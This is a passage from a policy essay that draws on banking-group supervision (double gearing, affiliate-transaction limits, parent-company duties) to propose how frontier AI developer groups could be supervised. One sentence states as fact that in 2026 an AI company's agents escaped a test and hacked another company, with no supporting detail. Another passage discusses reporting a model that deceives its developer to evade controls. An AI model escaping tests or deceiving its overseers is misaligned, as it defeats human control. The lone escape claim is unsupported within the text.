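| Surplus or shortfall | +20 | +20 | −60 |

Each bank meets its capital requirement on its own, but outsiders have put only $100 million into the group, which needs $160 million. If the subsidiary's borrowers default on $100 million, the subsidiary loses all its capital. The parent's shares in it are then worthless, so the parent loses its capital too. The group has used the same money to support two sets of loans, which regulators call double gearing.

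Consolidation removes the double count by treating the two banks as one business. The supervisor adds their loans together and does the same with their deposits. It then cancels the parent's $100 million of shares in the subsidiary against the subsidiary's $100 million of capital, since a business cannot raise capital from itself. This leaves only the outside shareholders' money, which the supervisor compares with the capital requirement for all $2 billion of loans.

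Groups that combine banks with insurers and securities firms need a different calculation, because each industry has its own capital rules. The Tripartite Group recommended several methods. In one, the supervisor adds up the requirements that each company's own regulator has set and compares the total with the group's outside capital. In the example, the requirements again total $160 million, against $100 million of outside capital. A harsher method deducts the parent's whole investment in the subsidiary from the parent's capital, which leaves the parent with nothing to meet its own $80 million requirement. This method catches double gearing but exaggerates the shortfall, because it leaves out the subsidiary's $20 million of surplus capital. The European Commission (2001) later proposed eliminating such multiple counting through the Financial Conglomerates Directive.

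Partly owned companies make a financial group's capital harder to calculate. The Tripartite Group would normally leave out a stake of less than 20%. For a stake of between 20% and 50%, it would count that percentage of the company's capital and of its capital requirement. For a subsidiary that the financial group controls, most members would count any shortfall in full, but they could not agree about surpluses. If a parent owns 60% of an insurer with $50 million more capital than it needs, some members would credit the financial group with all $50 million. Others would credit it with $30 million, because the rest belongs to other shareholders.

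Consolidation also removes some information that a supervisor needs. Loans between two companies in a group cancel out, so the consolidated balance sheet does not show that one company depends on the other. It also does not show which company has the capital. The Tripartite Group therefore wanted supervisors to keep examining each regulated company separately.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Supervisors can extend these calculations to some unregulated companies. They can estimate a capital requirement for a leasing firm, for example, by applying the rules for the regulated business it most resembles. This method does not work for a steelworks, which does not resemble any regulated financial business. Bank capital rules mainly cover the risk that borrowers fail to repay, and supervisors cannot sensibly use them to estimate the risk that a furnace breaks down or the price of steel falls.

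Mixed conglomerates are mainly commercial or industrial groups that contain at least one regulated financial company. The Tripartite Group concluded that a meaningful capital assessment of such a group as a whole was "just not possible". It preferred that these conglomerates put their financial companies under a separate holding company, so that supervisors could do the usual calculations for that part of the group.

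Supervisors had to deal with existing mixed groups. When a mixed company headed a group, supervisors in Belgium and Luxembourg used information about the group to assess it qualitatively instead of consolidating its figures. Swiss rules required banks to hold capital of 40% against their stakes in non-financial companies, five times the usual 8%. This requirement was a blunt way to discourage such stakes and hardly measured their risk.

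The Tripartite Group also considered a more ambitious method for purely financial groups. Supervisors would sort everything a group owned and owed by type of risk, regardless of which company it belonged to, and apply common standards to the risks that banks, insurers and securities firms shared. Some members doubted that the results could ever be accurate enough to justify the work, and all agreed that the method would not be practical for some time. Regulators struggled to find a common measure for loans, shares and insurance policies, even though these all produce losses in money. They will probably find it much harder to devise one for the dangers of AI models.

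### Wills's case for supervising AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should oversee AI developers much as they oversee banks. By his definition, supervision gives officials access to private information and discretion over how to act on it. The law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision.

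Supervisors would receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could ask for more information, review internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. At first they might only share good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

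In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that a government should use supervision only if no other approach would work, the aim is important enough to outweigh the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions because rigid rules would soon be out of date, and supervisors could build up expertise before deciding which rules were necessary. They would also find out about models that a developer was using internally but had not released.

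Wills describes many of the risks as speculative, especially the most serious ones, and proposes supervision as a way to watch for them without holding back useful work. The case for watching grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked another company.

He acknowledges that officials might use their powers arbitrarily, defer too much to the industry or gradually take on tasks that belong to other regulators. Developers might not know what they had to do to comply. Supervisors with access to company secrets would also be a target for hackers. Theft would be particularly serious for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The best precaution is probably for supervisors to examine the weights on the developer's premises and never take a copy away.

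There are good reasons to make this supervision continuous and to give each developer its own team of supervisors. A company that knows exactly what its supervisor will measure can arrange to do well on it, so the supervisor needs to be able to ask unexpected questions. Tests just before a model's release can come too late, because the developer may already have used the model for months to write code or help train its successor. Supervisors who have followed one developer for years are also more likely to notice changes.

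The team would receive frequent reports and automatic alerts, and would occasionally examine one subject in depth. It would normally start with the developer's own risk management. The team could try to reproduce test results that looked surprising.

This would be affordable while there are few frontier developers. If the supervisor assigned 21 people to each of six groups, the New York Fed's average including risk specialists, it would need 126 staff. Even if each were paid the $1 million a year that Thomas suggests for engineers at his proposed standards body, they would cost $126 million a year, or about 0.6% of the revenue of Cloud alone.

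However, Wills proposes to supervise developers, not the groups they belong to. His supervisors could attend Lab's meetings, but not necessarily the meeting where Parent decided to give Platform a copy of the model. Extending his proposal to the whole group is an inference from banking supervision.

### What an AI supervisor would inspect

A supervisor of the example group would want to know at least five things.

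| Subject | Where in the group | How to check | What a total would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Lab and Platform | Cloud's records of the computing power it supplied | Computing power used, but not the danger of the models |
| Chips | Mainly Cloud | Purchase records and visits to data centres | How much training the group could do |
| Stored weights | Lab, Platform and Cloud's storage | Access logs and searches of storage | Number of copies, but not the safeguards on each |
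| Internal use | Any company that uses the model | Logs and interviews with staff | Very little, since marketing and AI research carry different risks |
| Incidents | Any company that uses or runs the model | Comparison of the companies' own accounts | A count of very different events |

A supervisor could use one company's records to check another's reports. Suppose Cloud assigns 50,000 chips to Lab for 90 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, for a total of about 1.56 × 10^26 operations. Lab reports one training run of 1.2 × 10^26. Lab might have used the other 3.6 × 10^25 operations for failed runs, small experiments or answering users' questions. But that is more than three times the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk, so Lab could also have trained a substantial model without reporting it. The supervisor could not tell which explanation was right from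 these figures alone, but it could ask Lab how it used the remaining operations.

The supervisor could make this comparison only if it had Cloud's records. The Tripartite Group's fallback is to get the information through the regulated company, but that would not work well here because Lab does not control Cloud. The supervisor would need a direct right to the records or some power over Parent.

The list of stored weights would probably be the most useful. It should include every copy, who can change it, what safeguards it has and which tests apply to it. In the example group, the list would show that Lab's copy has filters and Platform's does not. The banking rules for partial stakes would not help, because the harm a copy could do does not depend on how much of the company holding it Parent owns. Parent owns 60% of Platform, but Platform has a whole copy of the model. The same would be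 true of Startup, in which Parent has a 30% stake, if it received a copy.

Supervisors should expect groups to update such a list continuously. In discussing large loans to one customer, the Tripartite Group pointed out that a report shows the position only on a given date, and it wanted groups to have their own systems for tracking these loans. Similarly, a list of models that was accurate on 31 March would miss a copy made on 2 April. The supervisor could test the list by checking the safeguards on a sample of the listed copies, then searching the group's storage for unlisted ones.

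Something like double gearing could also happen with safety staff. Suppose Lab has 30 engineers who can respond when a model behaves dangerously. Lab's emergency plan requires 20 of them, and Platform's plan relies on borrowing 20 from the same team. The team is large enough for either plan alone. But a flaw in the model they share could cause emergencies at both companies on the same day, and the group would then need 40 engineers, 10 more than it has. A supervisor who saw both plans would find the shortage by counting each engineer once.

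The two companies could also rely on each other's precautions. Lab might judge the model safe because it expects Platform to keep the filters, while Platform removes them because Lab has already tested the model. A supervisor might find either company's safety assessment reasonable on its own, and would have to read both to see that nobody had tested the version that Platform released.

### Why there is no total

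AI risk has no common unit of measurement comparable to capital. Capital is useful for supervising a banking group because losses at every company in the group can be measured in money and covered with more of it. In the double-gearing example, the calculation shows the supervisor a $60 million shortfall, which the group could fix by raising that amount.

Computing power is easy to add up but does not measure danger, since Platform needed almost none to remove the filters. Scores on capability tests cannot be added up, because two copies of a model that scores 140 do not amount to a model that scores 280. The score is also the same whether ten people or ten million can use the model.

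Expected deaths would be a common unit if anyone could estimate them reliably. For Platform's copy, the estimate would depend on how many users wanted to build a weapon, how much the model would help them and whether anything else would stop them. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. Even good estimates for each model might not add up to the right total, since someone could combine two models and do more harm than with either alone.

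### Whether an inventory is enough

A supporter of group supervision can reply that the supervisor does not need to total the group's risk. It could instead keep an inventory of the group's models and chips and check that the group has good processes for finding and controlling its risks.

Banking offers some support for this. Much of the Federal Reserve's work is checking such processes, and the Belgian and Luxembourg authorities supervised mixed groups without consolidating their figures. According to the Toronto Centre's *Group Wide Consolidated Supervision in Bank and Financial Groups*, the Basel capital framework does not capture several risks of belonging to a group, including contagion and the bank's lack of autonomy. These risks are greater in mixed groups, where capital calculations are least useful. Ehrentraud and colleagues propose group-wide rules for large technology companies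 in finance that would mostly cover governance, conduct, the ability to keep services running, and dependence between companies. The rules would cover the whole group's financial soundness only where appropriate.

Some members of the Tripartite Group thought that a group-wide capital total could do more harm than good when the regulated company was very small compared with the rest of its group and the law strictly limited dealings between them. Lab is small enough, with about 1.5% of its group's revenue, but no law limits its dealings with Platform, so a supervisor could not safely ignore the rest of the group.

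These precedents are weaker than they look, because bank supervisors seldom rely on processes alone. The Federal Reserve also assesses a bank's capital and liquidity, and the Tripartite Group wanted each regulated company in a mixed group to keep meeting its own capital requirement. An AI supervisor would have no comparable measure, even for Lab. It might be impressed by a well-written safety process without having an independent way to tell that the process was failing.

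A numerical limit also makes it harder for a supervisor to put off a decision. BCCI's supervisors knew about its very large loans in 1988 and did nothing effective about them. An AI supervisor with only a general impression that a group had become riskier might find it even easier to wait.

Yes-or-no rules could partly replace a numerical limit. For example, the law could forbid a company to release a model without the safeguards that its safety assessment assumed, and require the group to name one person responsible for each copy. The Tripartite Group suggested something similar for large loans to one customer, with "trigger points" at which the supervisors would have to discuss what to do. For AI, triggers could include a copy missing from the inventory or a test result that the supervisor could not reproduce.

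Bank supervisors need a total partly because they let strength in one company make up for weakness in another. An AI supervisor usually should not, because excellent security at Lab does not make Platform's unfiltered copy safer. For dangers of this kind, the inventory is better than a total, which would hide Platform's weakness. The supervisor could order Platform to restore the filters or withdraw the model without knowing the whole group's risk.

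The reply fails when every company obeys the rules but the group may be doing too much at once. Suppose Lab plans to train a model with ten times as much computing power, while Cloud and Platform plan to let the current model run most of their operations. Each company has a sound process and has reviewed its own plan. The supervisor suspects that the group could not cope if both plans went wrong in the same year, and wants it to postpone one. A bank supervisor could justify such an order by pointing to a $60 million shortfall. The AI supervisor would have to rely on its own judgement, and Parent's lawyers would ask how it had decided that two plans were too many.

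## Limits on what group companies may pass to one another

A supervisor who cannot add up a group's risk can still restrict what its companies pass to one another. American bank law has imposed such restrictions since 1933. Whoever controls a group can move losses, bad loans and favours to the company where a supervisor is least likely to notice them, or where somebody else will bear the cost, which in a bank may be the depositors.

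### Slater Walker's bank

Rule (2026), in *A ‘group washing machine’ and ‘tangled skein’*, describes a British case from the 1970s. The financier Jim Slater ran a group that bought and sold companies. In 1968 it acquired control of a bank, which then financed both the purchases and the sales. The bank lent more than two and a half times as much to other companies in the group as it lent to outsiders. Two-thirds of the outside loans also served the group, because they went to companies that had bought its businesses.

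The bank also took deposits from its sister companies, which made its net exposure to them look manageable. But the net figure was reliable only if the bank could set the deposits against the loans when those companies failed, and that was doubtful.

When the group got into trouble in 1975, the Bank of England made £130 million available so that Slater's bank could repay its depositors. George Blunden, the head of banking supervision, wanted to liquidate the bank and protect depositors at a cost of £10 million to £70 million, but other officials thought the bank was too entangled with the group to separate at reasonable cost. The Bank of England therefore guaranteed £40 million of the bank's loans to keep the group from failing, and in 1977 it bought the bank for more than it was worth. Because of the entanglement, Slater's shareholders and bondholders had in effect received a share of the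 help meant for depositors.

The problem persists. In December 2019 British supervisors ordered Wyelands Bank to limit its exposure to the Gupta family's group, which controlled it. They later fined the bank, partly for concentrating too much risk in connected companies.

### Sections 23A and 23B

American law tries to prevent such entanglement. The Federal Reserve's *Section 23A. Relations with affiliates* limits a bank's "covered transactions" with any one affiliate to 10% of the bank's capital and surplus (roughly, its owners' money), and those with all affiliates together to 20%. Covered transactions include loans to an affiliate, guarantees on its behalf, and purchases of its shares or assets. Most of the bank's own subsidiaries are treated as part of the bank, so their covered transactions with affiliates count toward the same limits.

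A bank with $1 billion of capital and surplus can therefore have up to $100 million of exposure to one affiliate and $200 million to all of them combined. The bank in the earlier example owns a leasing company, and its parent also owns a supermarket chain. If the bank lends the supermarkets $70 million and the leasing company lends them $40 million, the total is $110 million, which is $10 million over the limit for one affiliate. If the supermarkets instead borrow $90 million and a sister property company borrows $80 million, a third affiliate can borrow no more than $30 million, although its own limit is $100 million.

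A loan to an outsider also counts if an affiliate ends up with the money. If the bank lends $25 million to an independent builder, who uses $15 million of it to buy land from the supermarkets, that $15 million counts as lending to the supermarkets and raises their total from $90 million to $105 million. A rule like this would have covered many of Slater's loans to the buyers of his businesses.

The affiliate must also provide collateral, which the bank can sell if the affiliate does not repay. The amount required depends on how reliable the collateral is.

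| Collateral | Amount needed for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|
| US government debt, or an earmarked deposit at the bank | $100 million |
| State or local government debt | $110 million |
| Other debt, including money owed by customers | $120 million |
| Shares, leases or other property | $130 million |

The collateral must remain sufficient for the life of the loan. If property securing a $100 million loan falls in value from $130 million to $117 million, it supports a loan of only $90 million, so the affiliate must repay $10 million or add $13 million of property. The affiliate cannot use its own shares or debts, or those of a sister company, as collateral. Loans fully secured by US government debt or earmarked deposits are exempt from the 10% and 20% caps, presumably because the bank is very unlikely to lose money on them.

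A bank may not buy a "low-quality asset", such as a loan more than 30 days overdue, from an affiliate unless it independently assessed the asset and committed to buying it before the affiliate acquired it. This ban applies even to sister banks with at least 80% common ownership, which are otherwise exempt from the caps when they deal with each other. It is meant to stop banks from shuffling bad loans between them, as John Heimann described.

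Congress added a rule about prices in 1987. The Federal Reserve's *Section 23B. Restrictions on Transactions with Affiliates* requires a bank to deal with affiliates on terms at least as favourable to the bank as those it would get from unrelated companies. If there are no comparable deals, the bank must use terms it would offer an outsider in good faith. The rule also covers assets the bank sells and services it supplies to an affiliate, which do not count toward the caps. For example, a bank that charges outsiders $10 million for processing payments cannot charge its parent $4 million for the same work. The parent may undercharge the bank, because the rule is meant to protect the bank.

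### General Electric

In July 2015 the Federal Reserve applied the market-terms rule to General Electric Capital, a finance company that was not a bank and had about $482 billion of assets. Its sole owner was General Electric, an industrial group whose main businesses included aviation and energy. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of regulators, had decided in 2013 that serious trouble at General Electric Capital could threaten the US financial system.

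In its order in the Federal Register (2015), the Federal Reserve required General Electric Capital to follow section 23B's rules for a bank's dealings with its affiliates when it dealt with its parent and the parent's other companies. The Federal Reserve did not impose the caps in section 23A, so the industrial companies could still do any amount of business with the finance company if they paid a fair price.

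General Electric Capital accepted that the rule was an appropriate safeguard against conflicts of interest, but wanted existing contracts exempted because revising them would be slow and expensive. The Federal Reserve refused a blanket exemption. It replied that revising a contract would cost General Electric money only if the contract had given it better terms than the market, in which case General Electric Capital had been subsidising its parent. This is a good argument, but it leaves out the cost of checking contracts that turn out to be fair.

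The restrictions were due to begin in January 2018 and would lapse if the Council withdrew its decision. General Electric was already selling most of its finance business, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) withdrew the decision in June 2016, so the restrictions never took effect. The order is a precedent for controlling a finance company's dealings with an industrial parent, but it provides no evidence of how well such controls work.

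### Barriers under stress

Two collapses in 1990 suggest that barriers inside a group can fail in a crisis. Drexel Burnham Lambert, an American investment bank, had a regulated brokerage firm below a holding company that no federal authority supervised. Herring (2003), in *International Financial Conglomerates*, writes that the brokerage was still among the best-capitalised in the country at the end of 1989. But Drexel specialised in risky corporate bonds, and buyers for them were disappearing. In February 1990 a rating agency's downgrade stopped the holding company from raising new short-term loans. GAO reports that managers took capital out of the brokerage to meet the holding company's needs, and that the whole firm eventually went bankrupt. The SEC then changed its rules to give itself more control over such withdrawals from May 1991, according to FINRA's *Adoption of Amendments to SEC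 Rule 15c3-1 Regarding Withdrawals of Net Capital*.

British and Commonwealth, a London financial group, failed differently. In April 1990 it stopped supporting Atlantic Computers, an insolvent leasing subsidiary. The Spectator's *Gunn in the wars* (1990) observed that the group could limit its liability for Atlantic's debts but not the damage to its name. The group also had to write off its whole investment in Atlantic, and it collapsed. Hansard (1995) lists its merchant bank, which had £410 million of assets, among the banks that closed in 1990.

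Borio and Filosa discussed both groups in *The changing borders of banking* (1994). Ehrentraud and colleagues report that Borio and Filosa thought market perceptions and ties within a group can undermine the separation between its companies, and that internal barriers "may not work when they are most needed". Managers may also choose to cross a barrier. Walter Wriston, a former chairman of Citicorp, told a US Senate committee considering a 1981 banking bill that no major bank would walk away from a subsidiary of its holding company.

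This doubt is stronger for some barriers than for others. A legal limit on withdrawals might have kept capital in Drexel's brokerage, but no limit on transactions could have saved British and Commonwealth's reputation. A barrier around an AI model is more like the limit on withdrawals, since it is meant to stop something from moving. But the pressure to lift it would probably come at a bad moment. If a rival released a better product and Platform began losing users, Parent would want Platform to have Lab's newest model at once, with as few restrictions as possible.

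### What moves inside a technology group

Financial regulators already have rules on sharing things other than money. According to Ehrentraud and colleagues, China requires companies under a financial holding company to get clients' consent before sharing their data, and to define who is responsible for what when the companies share sales teams, computer systems or premises.

The rules in the following table extend these precedents to the example group. They are inferences, not existing proposals.

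| What moves | What a rule could require | Whether the group can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Approval before the transfer; Lab's safeguards stay on the copy | Not with certainty |
| Fine-tuned versions | New tests before use; a record of the original model | Not with certainty |
| Distilled versions | A record of any bulk use of Lab's output for training; tests of the new model | Not with certainty |
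| Access to unreleased models on Lab's machines | A log of users and purposes; the same safeguards as for outsiders | Mostly, since Lab can end access |
| Chips | A record of who uses them; approval above a set amount | Yes, for future use |
| Training data | A record of its source; approval for dangerous material | Not with certainty |
| Staff | A record of transfers; a minimum safety team at Lab | Partly, since people keep what they have learned |

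A useful test for weights, based on section 23B, is whether Lab would give an unrelated company a copy on the same terms. If Lab would require an outsider to keep the filters, it should have to require the same of Platform. A supervisor could check by reading Lab's contracts with its other customers. But the test is only as strict as Lab's ordinary practice. Platform can have the weights if Lab publishes them for anyone to download, but perhaps should not have them if Lab never gives them to outsiders.

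A record of weight transfers would miss distillation. Platform could send Lab's model a million questions and train a smaller model on the answers without receiving the weights. It could also pay an outside contractor to do this. Section 23A counts a loan to an outsider as a loan to an affiliate when the affiliate gets the money. An AI rule could similarly treat the contractor's model as a transfer to Platform.

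Chips are the only item in the table for which a numerical cap would work much as it does in banking, because a chip in use by one company is unavailable to another. Suppose Platform may use up to 3,000 of Cloud's chips without approval. At the speed assumed earlier (4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip), the chips would perform about 9.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, just under the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. Platform could pass the threshold by running them for another week, so the cap should apply to total operations over a year or more. Even a strict cap would not stop Platform from removing the filters.

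Rules about data need more care. Ehrentraud and colleagues point out that shared data and technology are the main competitive advantage of large technology groups, and that limits on sharing could remove much of their reason to offer financial services. A general ban on sharing data between Lab and Platform would have a similar drawback. A rule limited to the most dangerous material, such as detailed data on making viruses more infectious, would be much less disruptive and would probably prevent most of the harm.

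It would be unreasonable to stop staff from changing jobs within the group. The supervisor has a better reason to object if Parent moves so many of Lab's safety engineers to Platform that Lab can no longer carry out its own emergency plan.

### Internal use under California's law

California's law deals mainly with internal use by the developer. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its own frontier models. It must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. However, if Parent orders Lab to send Platform a copy, the transfer is authorised. Lab could promise in its framework that its safeguards will still apply when any sister company receives the model, but the law does not clearly require Lab to do so.

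The definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces also focus on the developer. A catastrophic risk must arise from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model. Platform is probably not a frontier developer, so risks from its storage and use of the model may count only if they result from something Lab did, such as deploying the model. It is unclear whether giving Platform a copy counts as deployment.

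Incident reporting raises the same problem. Lab must report a model that deceives Lab to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the model deceived Platform's staff instead and nobody was hurt, the law, on a literal reading, would not require a report. This seems a poor result, since the behaviour would be just as worrying at either company. The legislature could fix it by referring to deception of "the frontier developer or any affiliate that holds the model".

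### Why copies are harder to control than loans

A bank with $1 billion of capital that lends an affiliate $100 million risks at most a tenth of its capital and has $100 million less to lend to others. But Lab still has its model after copying it to Platform, so it gives up nothing that would make it hesitate. A percentage cap would not help either, because the first complete copy can do nearly all the harm, and a tenth of a copy is useless to Platform.

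A loan also ends when the borrower repays it. Platform can delete its copy of the model, but neither Lab nor a supervisor can be certain that nobody made another. An AI rule therefore has to apply mainly before the transfer, whereas a bank supervisor can often correct an excessive loan afterwards.

Section 23A restricts only the bank and its subsidiaries, which is enough because the money has to leave one of them. But once Platform has a model, it can pass a copy to Startup without Lab's help or knowledge. The duties must therefore apply to every company that holds a copy.

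The requirement that collateral be sufficient at all times carries over fairly well. Lab's safeguards should be in place for as long as Platform has the model, not just on the day it arrives.

Lab could avoid some of these problems by keeping the weights and letting Platform use the model on Lab's own machines. This access is more like a loan that the lender can call in, because Lab can monitor Platform's use of the model and end it. However, Lab could not take back the answers Platform had already received, including any used for distillation.

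Requiring approval raises two practical objections. First, Lab may run thousands of copies of a model to serve its users, and no supervisor could approve each one. Second, Parent could avoid a rule about transfers between companies by moving Platform's product team into Lab. The answer to both is to require approval whenever a new group of people gains the power to alter a model or remove its safeguards, regardless of which company employs them. Routine copying under Lab's existing controls would need only a record.

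### A transfer from Lab to Platform

An invented rule for the example group might contain these requirements:

1. Nobody may give another company the weights of a frontier model without the supervisor's approval.
2. The company asking for them must explain why access on Lab's machines would not be enough.
3. It must keep every safeguard that Lab's safety assessment assumed, and repeat Lab's tests after altering the model.
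4. It must not pass the copy on without a new approval, and must delete it when the approval ends.

On 1 March Platform asks for a copy of the model so that it can train it to manage users' accounts. Lab offers to do the training itself. Platform objects that it would then have to send Lab its users' private messages without their consent. The supervisor accepts this objection and approves one copy, on named machines in Cloud's data centre, for a year.

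Platform trains the model further, using 10^24 operations, and repeats Lab's tests with the filters on. Lab's version gave useful help with 2 of 1,000 test requests about weapons, but Platform's version gives useful help with 30. The extra training has made the model better at answering requests that get past the filters. Under the third requirement Platform cannot release this version, so it spends two months bringing the number back down to 2.

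Platform then asks to remove the filters because they add half a second to every reply. Lab assumed in its assessment that the filters would be in place, so it has to test the model without them. The model helps with 400 of the 1,000 requests. The supervisor refuses to let Platform remove the filters, whereas in the original example Platform did not have to ask anyone.

If Parent thinks Platform is losing too many users because of the delay, it may press Lab and Platform to go ahead anyway. Cloud's records would help here. Cloud could also refuse to run any version not on the supervisor's list. But Parent controls Cloud too, so the supervisor would have to inspect the machines from time to time.

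Platform eventually abandons the project and deletes its copy of the weights. Cloud's logs show that an automatic system had also made a backup, which Platform deletes as well. They also show that on 9 May an engineer downloaded the full weights to a computer outside the data centre. The supervisor can have that computer searched and question the engineer, but it cannot prove that nobody copied the weights from there. A bank that had lent Platform $100 million could close its file once the loan was repaid, but the supervisor has to keep its file open because another copy may exist.

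## What the parent company must answer for

In the transfer example, Parent would break no rule by pressing Lab and Platform to ignore the supervisor's refusal. Bank law addresses this problem by placing some duties directly on the company at the top of a group. A parent needs permission to own a bank, its directors must be fit for the role, and it must manage risk across the group. In the United States it is also supposed to support the bank in a crisis, the duty that regulators have found hardest to enforce.

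### Permission to own a bank

Congress first regulated American bank holding companies in 1933. A holding company needed a permit from the Federal Reserve to vote its shares in certain banks, and to get one it had to keep a reserve of assets it could easily sell. But a company that did not vote its shares did not need a permit. *Samson's Toupée* (2024), by the law professor Levitin, reports that only 18 of the 114 known holding companies had a permit by 1954.

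The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 was much harder to avoid. A company needs the Federal Reserve's approval before it takes control of a bank, and a holding company needs approval again for each additional bank it acquires. The Federal Reserve considers the finances, managers and prospects of both the company and the bank. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the Federal Reserve could reject an unsound company even if the purchase would not make the company any less sound. The Court observed that otherwise the Federal Reserve would have to approve a company with corrupt managers because owning a bank would not make them more corrupt.

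The European Union used to place group-wide requirements mainly on the bank, although a bank cannot always make its parent obey. A 2019 directive known as CRD V therefore added Article 21a, which requires many holding companies to obtain approval themselves. A guide by the European Central Bank, or ECB, lists the main conditions:

- The parent can coordinate its subsidiaries, manage conflicts between them and enforce its policies throughout the group.
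- The group's structure does not obstruct supervision.
- The parent's directors and major shareholders are suitable.

The parent must keep meeting these conditions after approval. If it does not, the supervisor can suspend its voting rights in the bank, stop it from paying dividends, or penalise its managers. It can also temporarily make another company in the group responsible for compliance, or order the parent to transfer its shares in the bank to the parent's own shareholders, which would remove the parent from the group.

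These rules close much of the gap that BCCI's holding company left. Under the European Union's directive, if a holding company owns a single bank, the bank's supervisor normally supervises the whole group. According to the CSSF's *Legal requirements and approval procedures of (mixed) financial holding companies*, Luxembourg's supervisor now has direct powers over such parents, though they face no extra financial requirements of their own. The National Bank of Belgium's *Approval and exemption regime for (mixed) financial holding companies* states that the regime is meant to ensure that the parent has the means to be held directly responsible for the group's compliance.

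A group can also change after its supervisor has approved it. In 1992 the Basle Committee wanted all the authorities involved to reconsider who was responsible for what after any significant reorganisation. Athanassiou and colleagues propose that large technology-based financial groups tell their supervisor in good time about major changes to their structure or strategy. This is weaker than a duty to get approval, but it would cover internal reorganisations, which a rule about acquisitions can miss.

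### The duty to support a failing bank

In 1984 the Federal Reserve adopted a rule that a bank holding company must be a "source of financial and managerial strength" to its banks, but it did not say how much money a parent might have to provide. Three years later it added that if a parent could help a failing bank but refused, this would generally be an unsafe practice, which the Federal Reserve has the power to stop.

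MCorp, a Texas holding company, tested the rule. It had more than $21 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *Top court backs Fed in MCorp dispute*, and its banks were losing heavily on property and energy loans. The Federal Reserve brought charges in October 1988. It ordered MCorp not to pay dividends or run down its other assets without permission, and to use everything it had to support the banks that were short of capital. The Federal Reserve and MCorp agreed to suspend the last order while MCorp sought help from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The FDIC refused in March 1989. Regulators then closed 20 of MCorp's 25 banks, and MCorp filed for bankruptcy and asked the courts to stop the Federal Reserve.

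In *Mcorp Financial, Inc. v. Board of Governors Federal Reserve System* (1990), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with MCorp. It held that Congress had let the Federal Reserve judge a company's finances when the company applied to own a bank, but had not let it order the company to put money into the bank afterwards. The court also thought that forced support would ignore MCorp's separate legal status and waste assets in breach of its duty to its shareholders. It added in a footnote that the Federal Reserve could possibly have demanded such support as a condition of its original approval.

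In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System v. MCorp Financial, Inc.* (1991), the Supreme Court overturned this ruling without deciding whether the rule was lawful. It held that the lower courts should not have intervened before the Federal Reserve reached a final decision. The Fifth Circuit then dismissed the case in *MCorp Financial, Inc. v. Board of Governors Federal Reserve System* (1992). That June, Levitin reports, the Federal Reserve dropped its order after MCorp put more capital into its remaining banks. The Federal Reserve got some of what it wanted, but the case left open whether it had been entitled to it.

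After the 2008 financial crisis, the FDIC sought money from the parents of the three largest banks that had failed. Levitin compares how much the FDIC claimed with how much it received.

| Bank | FDIC's claim against the parent | What the FDIC received |
|---|---|---|
| IndyMac | Over $5 billion | About $5.6 million |
| Washington Mutual | No total given; over $4 billion for tax items alone | $843.9 million from tax refunds |
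| Colonial | $1 billion | About $263 million in tax refunds and insurance payments |

The larger recoveries came from disputes over who owned particular assets, not from the duty to support the bank. Colonial's parent had at least signed an agreement to use its financial resources to help the bank meet its capital requirements. But a bankruptcy court found the promise to "assist" the bank too vague to enforce under a special rule for such commitments. The court also held that the parent had made the promise to the wrong regulator, a ruling Levitin considers mistaken.

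Congress put the duty into law in 2010, which largely answers the objection that the Federal Reserve had invented it. But the law defined a source of strength as a company with the "ability" to help, and as of 2024 regulators had not written the detailed rule that Congress wanted within a year. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC did not file a claim in the parent's bankruptcy. Levitin concludes that a parent owes nothing for a failed bank unless it has agreed to pay. An investor in the debt of Silicon Valley Bank's parent, who would benefit from this reading, later hired him as a consultant. He admits that most of these cases settled before any court ruled on the main question. Still, the FDIC's reluctance to argue that parents must pay suggests that it had similar doubts.

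Regulators have done better when they acted before a bank failed. They pressed the parent of the Bank of New England to put about $500 million into the bank. After the bank failed anyway, the parent's bankruptcy trustee sued and got $140 million back, which apparently left the FDIC with $360 million.

Under other American rules, parents make commitments in advance. A bank short of capital must produce a recovery plan, which regulators can accept only if the parent guarantees it. The guarantee is limited to the shortfall or 5% of the bank's assets, whichever is smaller. For a bank with $10 billion of assets and a $700 million shortfall, the limit is $500 million. The parent can refuse to give the guarantee and let regulators close the bank.

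The parent companies of eight American banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system must also raise money for a rescue in advance. Their equity and long-term debt must together equal at least 18% of the group's risk-weighted assets. If a bank in the group suffers heavy losses, the parent is expected to use these resources to restore the bank's capital, and the parent's investors bear the loss.

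Levitin would go further and make every holding company guarantee all of its banks' debts. Lenders would then charge a parent more if its bank took more risk, which might restrain the bank even when regulators missed the danger. But a guarantee would be worth little if the parent had no money. IndyMac's parent eventually accepted that it owed the FDIC $58.4 million but could pay only about a tenth of that. A guarantee is therefore much more useful if a reserve also backs it.

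### Commercial companies that own banks

The most useful precedent for AI may be the industrial loan company, a lender that can take insured deposits but the Bank Holding Company Act does not usually treat as a bank. Commercial firms such as BMW and Target have owned such lenders. As the FDIC explains, an industrial loan company's parent avoids both the Act's limits on nonbanking business and supervision by the Federal Reserve.

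Since April 2021 the FDIC has required new parents of this kind to sign a written agreement with it and the lender. The Code of Federal Regulations lists eight commitments the agreement must contain. The parent must give the FDIC a list of all its subsidiaries every year, let the agency examine any of them, and report on how it controls financial and operational risks. It must keep the lender's capital and available cash at levels the FDIC considers appropriate. It must hold fewer than half the seats on the lender's board. The other commitments cover record-keeping, an annual audit of the lender and the treatment of its taxes.

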